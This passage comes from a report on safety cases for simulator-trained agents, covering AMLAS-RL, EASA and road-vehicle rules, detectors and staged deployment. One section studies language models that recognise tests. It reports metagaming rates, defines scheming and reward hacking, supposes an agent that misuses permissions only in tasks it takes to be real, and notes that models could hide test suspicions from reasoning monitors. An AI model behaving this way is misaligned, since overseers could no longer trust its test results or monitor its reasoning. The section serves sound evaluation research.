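Some harmful requests are too rare to appear reliably in a sample of conversations. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. With about 700,000 responses, Williams and colleagues could expect to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least once in 35,000, and only if the audit caught everything that appeared ten times. Grading errors can also outnumber such rare failures, as labelling errors can in a database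 of driving scenes.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more conversations of the kinds likely to cause trouble and correcting for this afterwards, as accelerated vehicle tests do.

Replaying past conversations to test a model is hardest when the agent uses tools. The files and services it would act on have changed since the original conversation, and running an untested model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. In 2026, some test environments turned out to be connected to real systems, although their designers believed they were not.

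Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI's own employees. They gave this model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. To measure realism, they showed a judge model a real and a simulated continuation in random order and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulation in 11.6% of cases without these aids and in 49.5% with them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

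### Agents that recognise a test

Unlike a delivery robot's policy, a language model has been trained on text that describes tests, and it may behave better when it recognises one. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced the results of some safety tests.

More testing doesn't remove this error. Suppose an agent misuses its permissions in 2% of the tasks it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, the developer measures a misuse rate of 0.2%. If it also mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests, its misuse rate on real tasks is 1.9%.

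Williams and colleagues measured in three ways whether GPT-5.2 recognized that it was being tested. A separate copy of the model read each finished transcript and classified it as a test or real use. Monitors also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was facing a safety test, and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone will check or grade its work.

| Transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions a safety test | Metagaming |
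|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

Scheming here means secretly working against the developers, and reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task. The first column shows that GPT-5.2 can identify these tests when asked, often from obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It doesn't show that the model was thinking about being tested while it worked. The other columns come closer to measuring this, but they count only what the model wrote down.

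Replayed conversations are almost identical to real ones on the first measure, and their rates on the other two are far closer to real use than those of the scheming and reward-hacking tests. This is good evidence that realism reduces recognition in ordinary chat. The comparison is less informative about rare, high-stakes situations, which developers have to invent because the logs contain so few.

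### Whether more realistic tests change behaviour

Testers often run invented situations in Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which an auditing model simulates the user and the tools. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and new measures to make the tests harder for models to recognise. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built an extension that simulates a programming agent at work inside an AI company.

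In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) supplied Petri's auditor with system prompts (standing instructions to the model), tool definitions and code from real deployments. In tests for reward hacking, the audits' "realism win rate", which measures how hard they are to tell from real use, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly.

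Recognising the test may never have affected reward hacking in these models, in which case the older, cruder tests were adequate for measuring it. Alternatively, the models may still have recognised the improved tests, since 32.8% leaves a clear difference from real use. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to compare the same behaviour in tests the model recognises and tests it doesn't.

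A high realism score also depends on the judge. A stronger agent may notice details that the judge missed, and it can investigate, for instance by checking whether a web page in the test matches what it knows of the real one. Monitoring the agent's reasoning for suspicions that it is being tested is not fully reliable either, because a model could stop writing those suspicions down but still act on them, and the measured rate would fall. Researchers can also compare forecasts with real misbehaviour rates after release. This comparison does not rely on what the model writes about tests, provided that the graders can detect the misbehaviour without reading its reasoning.

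## Building and judging the safety argument

A simulated failure rate, a coverage figure and a distance from the target distribution each support only part of the claim that a system is safe to use. The safety case combines them into one argument. An assessor, who may work for a regulator or a customer, then checks the argument for flaws.

### Five premises and what would defeat them

The claim that a simulator-trained agent fails less often than a stated limit rests on five premises.

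| Premise | Evidence to ask for | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers described the environment correctly | Real logs with raw recordings, the source and date of each frequency, evidence on which conditions occur together | Failures cluster around a variable that nobody listed |
| The suite represents that environment | A joint comparison with real counts, the number of scenarios for each dangerous condition, a log of visited states | A dangerous category is empty, or the "real" counts came from the suite itself |
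| The simulator is adequate | Matched real and simulated runs in each category, using the manoeuvres the trained policy uses | The policy relies on grip, sight or time that the real machine lacks |
| The testers used independent scenarios | Scenarios the developers never saw, and the results of every candidate policy | The developers used the test results to choose or retrain the policy |
| The results meet the limit | An upper confidence bound, for each dangerous category as well as overall | The bound lies above the limit |

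Statistical confidence covers only the last row. If any other premise is false, the confidence interval is just as narrow but does not apply to real operation. An assessor who is 95% sure of each premise, and whose doubts are independent, should be only 77% sure that all five hold.

Engineers can sometimes account for a gap in the test suite by assuming that the robot always fails in the missing condition and adding those failures to the measured rate. The first section's matched suite, which lacks reversing cars, gave a failure rate of 0.081%. If real counts show that such cars appear on at most 0.1% of trips, the overall rate would be at most about 0.18%. The safety argument would then hold for a limit of 0.25% but not for one of 0.15%. This method works only when someone has counted how often the missing condition occurs, so it can't cover conditions that nobody thought of.

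The independence of a second test team is easy to overstate. If the team draws new scenarios from the developers' generator, it gets different streets and traffic, but if the generator never produces a reversing car, neither team tests the agent with one. For a software agent based on a language model, testers also need evidence that it behaves the same way whether or not it recognises that it is being tested.

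### AMLAS-RL

A safety case is hard to assemble after the work is finished, because by then nobody remembers why the training scenarios were chosen. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, set out a procedure for building it during development. They work at the University of York and call the procedure AMLAS-RL, after AMLAS, an existing method for systems that learn from labelled data. It has six stages:

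1. Scoping: the team describes the system and its environment, and decides which safety requirements the learned component has to meet.
2. Safety requirements: the team turns these into requirements that engineers can build to. In reinforcement learning they mostly concern whole sequences of actions, because nobody can say in advance which single action in which state is safe.
3. Data management: the team sets requirements for the data. The original method then produces data sets, but here the team writes a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan.
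4. Model learning: the developers design the reward, train one or more policies, and pick the best on the internal tests.
5. Model verification: a separate team tests that policy under the verification plan, which the developers have not seen.
6. Deployment: the team tests the complete system in operational scenarios and keeps a log of erroneous behaviour. The log has to record sequences of states, since a collision may result from a choice made many steps earlier.

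Every stage ends with a written part of the safety argument and the evidence for it. If a requirement is not met, the team goes back to an earlier stage.

The data requirements in stage 3 concern four properties. Imrie and colleagues apply them to the simulator, because the simulator generates the agent's data.

| Property | What it means for a simulator | A breach in the delivery robot's training |
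|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Simulated inputs match those of the deployed system | The simulated camera never has rain on its lens |
| Accuracy | The simulator reproduces real dynamics | Wheels never slip on wet paving |
| Balance | The training plan makes the agent explore, and return to states where appropriate | The robot learns a detour and stops entering crowds |
| Completeness | The simulator covers the operating environment | No car ever reverses across the pavement |

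Relevance and accuracy correspond to sensor and dynamics fidelity, and completeness corresponds to coverage. Balance is the closest of the four to representativeness, but it is less strict because it requires an appropriate distribution without requiring the team to state the real distribution. A training set in which a quarter of the episodes involve reversing cars could therefore count as balanced.

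Imrie and colleagues acknowledge a problem with the order of the stages, which they leave to future work. Developers fix the data requirements in stage 3 and design the reward in stage 4, but the reward influences which states the agent explores and so changes the data. Until this is resolved, developers can recount visited states after each change to the reward and stop using the earlier counts as evidence of balance or completeness.

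### The vehicle example

Imrie and colleagues work through the stages with a simulated vehicle that carries goods to a destination. Eight unsafe zones and one obstacle lie in the area, and the simulator places everything at random. The policy receives 48 range-sensor readings and sets the speed of the left and right wheels. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step. It has to meet three requirements:

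- reach the destination before its energy runs out, with a probability of at least 60%;
- spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones;
- collide with the obstacle on at most 10% of missions.

The developers tested the trained policy in 1,000 random trials. The verification team then ran 500 random trials and 250 that began 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It used another 5,000 trials to build a simplified mathematical model. The intervals below are calculated from the published results.

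| Test | Trials | Reached destination | 95% interval | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' test | 1,000 | 60.2% | 57.2–63.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| Verification, random starts | 500 | 60.8% | 56.5–65.1% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Verification, near the obstacle | 250 | 57.6% | 51.5–63.7% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Simplified model | 5,000 | 60.4% | 59.0–61.8% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

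Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle complies in random trials but fails the first two requirements near the obstacle. For the 60% requirement, the results aren't precise enough to establish either conclusion. All four intervals include 60%, so the true success rate could lie on either side of it, and chance alone could easily produce the difference between 60.8% and 57.6%. If the true rate is 60.4%, the team would need about 57,000 trials to raise the lower end of the interval to 60%, which is feasible in a simulator. With 1,000 trials, the policy would have to succeed in about 63% of them to pass.

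The developers' own result deserves the least weight if they had several policies to choose from. If ten policies all had a true success rate of 58% and each ran 1,000 trials, the highest score would average 60.4%, and the developers would hand over a policy that falls short of the requirement. Fresh trials by the verification team remove this bias, which is a good reason for stage 5.

The simplified model adds little here as a separate check. The verification team reduced each situation to the vehicle's status, its remaining energy and its distances from the obstacle and the unsafe zones. They used the 5,000 trials to estimate the probability of moving from each reduced state to each of the others, and used a program called PRISM to calculate the overall chance of success. If the probabilities are simple shares of the recorded moves, and the calculation begins with the same mix of starting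 states, that chance is exactly the share of the 5,000 trials that succeeded. Such a model is more useful for studying what an average doesn't show, such as how the vehicle performs once it has less than 50 units of energy left and is close to the obstacle.

The result for unsafe zones has a different defect, because the requirement applies to every mission but 15.94 is an average over missions. If the vehicle spent 80 steps in unsafe zones on one mission in five and none on the rest, the average would be 16. The reported average alone is consistent with no mission breaking the 20-step limit and also with three-quarters of them breaking it. An average of 23.48, however, means that at least one mission exceeded the limit.

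The other figures suggest that long stays in unsafe zones do occur. A trial ends when the vehicle arrives, collides or runs out of energy, so about 32% of the developers' trials must have ended because the vehicle ran out. Successful missions used only 89 units of energy on average, so a vehicle that uses all 250 without arriving has probably got stuck or gone round in circles. If that happens inside an unsafe zone, the vehicle can spend far more than 20 steps there. The developers should publish the share of missions that spend more than 20 steps in unsafe zones. The requirement also needs to state a permitted share, because no number of trials can show that something never happens.

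The collision requirement has the best support. With 27 collisions in 500 random trials, the upper end of the interval for the collision rate is about 8%, below the limit of 10%. Near the obstacle, the upper end is about 12%, so the evidence there is insufficient.

An assessor would also question the earlier premises. Imrie and colleagues reason that objects can be in any unoccupied position, so they place them uniformly at random. But possible positions need not be equally likely. If a loading bay sits next to the obstacle, many real missions will start there. If the success rate is 57.6% for those missions and 60.8% for the others, the overall rate drops below 60% once more than a quarter of missions start beside the obstacle.

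Imrie and colleagues also assume that the simulator, Safety-Gymnasium, captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly. This simplifies the example but leaves the third premise untested. They plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot trained in a different simulator.

The printed formulas contain the kind of errors that assessors should look for. The reward subtracts a cost, but the listed costs are already negative (−0.1 in an unsafe zone and −10 for a collision), so as written, the vehicle would gain 10 points by hitting the obstacle. The formal version of the first requirement uses the code for a collision instead of the code for arrival, so it requires a collision on at least 60% of missions. Judging by the results, the software probably implemented both correctly. A collision rate of 7.56% is also impossible in exactly 1,000 trials. A safety case should therefore include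 the source code and the raw results so that an assessor can rerun the calculation.

Despite these defects, the procedure worked. Based on the random trials alone, the vehicle would have gone on to deployment, but the 250 targeted trials revealed a weakness that the average had hidden. Imrie and colleagues advise returning to stage 3.

### What aviation regulators ask for

European aviation has the most detailed guidance on training data. In March 2024 EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, which previews the evidence it expects to ask of applicants. Several of its objectives concern data:

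- Applicants divide their data into a training set, a validation set for tuning the model and a test set. For safety-related uses, the test set has no data point in common with the other two.
- They verify that each set is complete, for example by cutting the range of operating conditions into small boxes and counting the data points in each.
- They verify that each set is representative, meaning that someone sampled it independently and "according to the right distribution".
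- They ideally collect the test set from real operation and add synthetic data where appropriate, such as for flight beyond normal limits.

EASA's guidance on representativeness sets no numerical threshold for how closely the data must match the true distribution, as Stefani and colleagues confirm. EASA concedes that reliable information about that distribution is hard to get, and that assessing completeness needs case-by-case expert judgement. Stefani and colleagues also describe an earlier trial by EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace that used pass-or-fail statistical tests. Those tests could reject data that visually matched the target.

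Stefani and colleagues recommend checking proportions before combinations, arguing that new data would invalidate an earlier check of combinations. The opposite order seems safer. Adding scenarios never removes a combination that the suite already contains, but adding them to fill an empty combination changes the proportions. Engineers should therefore check the proportions again at the end, whichever check they do first.

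Issue 02 covers learning from labelled data and, to a lesser extent, from unlabelled data. EASA left reinforcement learning to a later issue. At first, EASA will accept systems trained on labelled data, but not at its two most critical assurance levels, and it will not accept any system that keeps learning in service.

These objectives need some interpretation for an agent trained in a simulator. There is no data file to divide into training, validation and test sets, so developers would have to divide scenarios instead and log the states the agent visits. The preference for real test data would probably rule out an agent tested only in its training simulator. EASA also wants applicants to state how much they rely on the training environment and to qualify it accordingly. For a reinforcement learning agent, that environment would presumably include the simulator.

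EASA is working towards rules that cover reinforcement learning but has not finished them. In November 2025 it issued a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, which sets out detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers learning from labelled and unlabelled data, and EASA will extend it to reinforcement learning later. The following June, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, which does cover reinforcement learning, as well as systems that operate without a person present. Comments closed on 12 August, and EASA still called it a proposed issue in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September.

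The September paper also suggests questions for authorities, including what the system should not be used for and how its operator will detect unexpected behaviour after deployment. EASA would like applicants to describe the limits of use, the data sources, the evidence and the monitoring before anyone discusses a detailed route to approval. Early answers help because a mistaken description of the environment takes far less work to correct before training than after.

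### Road vehicles

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It tells developers to set and verify safety requirements for their data sets but lets them choose the numerical limits.

The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers that rely on simulation to show that their simulation tools are credible. United Nations guidelines on validating automated driving take the same approach. Their criteria are what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces measured data, whether its data and code are sound, whether its users are competent, and whether it fits its purpose.

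As adopted in 2022, the EU regulation gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative target. This target limits harm but sets no requirement for representativeness. By the 3/n rule, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate it directly, which would take a hundred vehicles running nonstop 34 years. Most of the argument will therefore rest on simulation and on premises that none of these documents quantifies.

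### Narrowing the operational design domain

If the engineers can't show that their suite represents the whole environment, they can restrict the system to the part they can show it represents. This helps most when they can tell before a trip begins whether the system will meet an excluded condition. For example, they can use a clock to keep the delivery robot off the street after dark and a map to keep it away from driveways.

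In the first section's example, reversing cars cause half the failures of a robot that trained without them. If 12% of its routes have driveways, avoiding those routes halves the failure rate, but the company loses 12% of its deliveries. Staging reversing cars for more training and tests may be cheaper.

Restricting where a trip starts does not always keep the vehicle out of the excluded states later. The operator of the York vehicle could forbid starts within 0.3 metres of the obstacle, but a vehicle that starts further away may still drive up to it. The engineers therefore have to check the logs to confirm that the vehicle no longer enters the excluded states. If it does, the safety case still needs evidence about those states.

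### Detecting departure while the system runs

Crowds, glare and broken paving can appear mid-trip, so a restricted system needs a monitor. The simplest kind checks named conditions, such as rain or darkness, against the ODD. An out-of-distribution detector can respond to conditions that nobody listed, because it compares the current observation with the training data and raises an alarm when they differ too much.

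EASA says that a program that compares data sets should give familiar data a high probability of belonging to the training distribution and unfamiliar data a low one. A detector has to meet the same two opposing demands, which is hard when unfamiliar conditions are rare. Suppose they occur on 0.3% of the robot's trips, and the detector catches 90% of them but also raises an alarm on 2% of familiar trips. In 100,000 trips, it catches 270 of the 300 unfamiliar ones and raises 1,994 false alarms, so only about 12% of its alarms are correct.

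Even a false-alarm rate of 2% per trip is hard to achieve. A robot that decides five times a second makes 4,500 decisions in a 15-minute trip. If errors were independent, the detector could raise a false alarm on only about one decision in 220,000. Errors in successive images tend to occur together, so the actual requirement is somewhat looser. Engineers can also require several alarms in a row before the robot reacts, but this delays its reaction.

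Studies of learned driving systems give little reason to rely on such detectors. The competence score that Braat and colleagues tested hardly predicted their planner's errors, and Oefinger and colleagues concede that general methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs do not yet exist. Neither result comes from a reinforcement learning agent on a real vehicle, so developers who want to rely on a detector have to measure its missed cases and false alarms on their own agent and vehicle.

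Detectors of this kind cannot catch some failures. In the earlier ambulance example, a detector that receives the same observation as the policy gets no sign of the problem, though one with a microphone might. A policy can also fail in familiar conditions, as the robot did with reversing cars in the invented training log, and the detector would not flag those failures.

### Falling back to a safe controller

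An alarm helps only if something safer can take over. Imrie and colleagues suggest a shield, which replaces the policy's action with a predefined one known to be safe. A delivery robot might stop, for example. Stopping is reasonable on a wide pavement but not halfway across a street, so the fallback may need a few rules, such as finishing a crossing before stopping.

The safety argument also has to include how often the fallback fails. Suppose the robot would fail on half of the 300 unfamiliar trips, or 150 times in 100,000 trips. With the detector, it fails on half of the 30 unfamiliar trips that the detector misses, or 15. It also stops on 2,264 trips. If 1% of stops cause accidents, they add about 23 failures, for a total of 38 instead of 150. If 6% of stops cause accidents, the benefit disappears. Most of these accidents would follow false alarms, so the engineers have to test the fallback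 in ordinary conditions as well as unusual ones.

A shield also changes the states in which the policy has to act. After an emergency stop, the robot may have to set off again from the middle of a crowd, which it never did in training. Engineers need to test the policy and the shield together, because separate tests do not cover the handover between them. If they add the shield before training ends, the agent can practise recovering from the shield's interventions, though it may also learn to depend on them.

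### Deploying in stages and updating the argument

Staged deployment limits the harm a false premise can do before someone notices it. The assurance case study *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes a simple pattern. The agent first learns in the BluebirdDT simulator. Engineers then fix its policy for a trial on live traffic data, during which the agent does not communicate directly with pilots.

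*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned commentary, reports that the new EASA proposal allows "shadow operations" to gather real-world data. In a common form of shadow operation, the agent chooses actions while a person or an older system stays in control. For the delivery robot, this would show how often each condition really occurs and how many false alarms its detector raises. It would not show what happens after the robot's own decisions. For example, if the robot would have turned left but the operator went right, the recording would contain only the street on the right.

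In the next stage, the agent acts under supervision. The engineers should count each intervention that prevented a collision as a failure, because otherwise an attentive supervisor would make an unsafe policy look safe.

Engineers can use the 3/n rule to plan how quickly to expand. After 1,000 trips without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%, so the next 5,000 trips could still bring up to 15 failures on average. Any stage five times as long as all the earlier ones together has this same upper bound of 15, whether those earlier stages had 1,000 trips or a million. A clean record therefore doesn't justify a large expansion if a single failure could kill someone. The company can expand in smaller steps, keep the robot slow, or keep a supervisor with it until other evidence lowers the bound.

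Which parts of the safety argument the engineers need to revisit depends on what has changed. If the agent moves to another city, they must revisit the description of the environment and its comparison with the suite. If it gets a new camera, they must revisit the tests of simulator fidelity, and also the failure rates if the policy responds differently to the new images. Retraining produces a new policy, which must be tested again. If the engineers build a training scenario from a failure on the street, that scenario can no longer serve as an independent test, so they need a steady supply of new test scenarios.

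Before each stage begins, the company should set the conditions for stopping it, such as any collision with a person, or more than 0.5% of trips falling in categories that the suite lacks. After a failure, people under pressure to continue can easily find a reason to call it exceptional. A rule agreed in advance obliges them to find out which premise was wrong before the robot goes out again.
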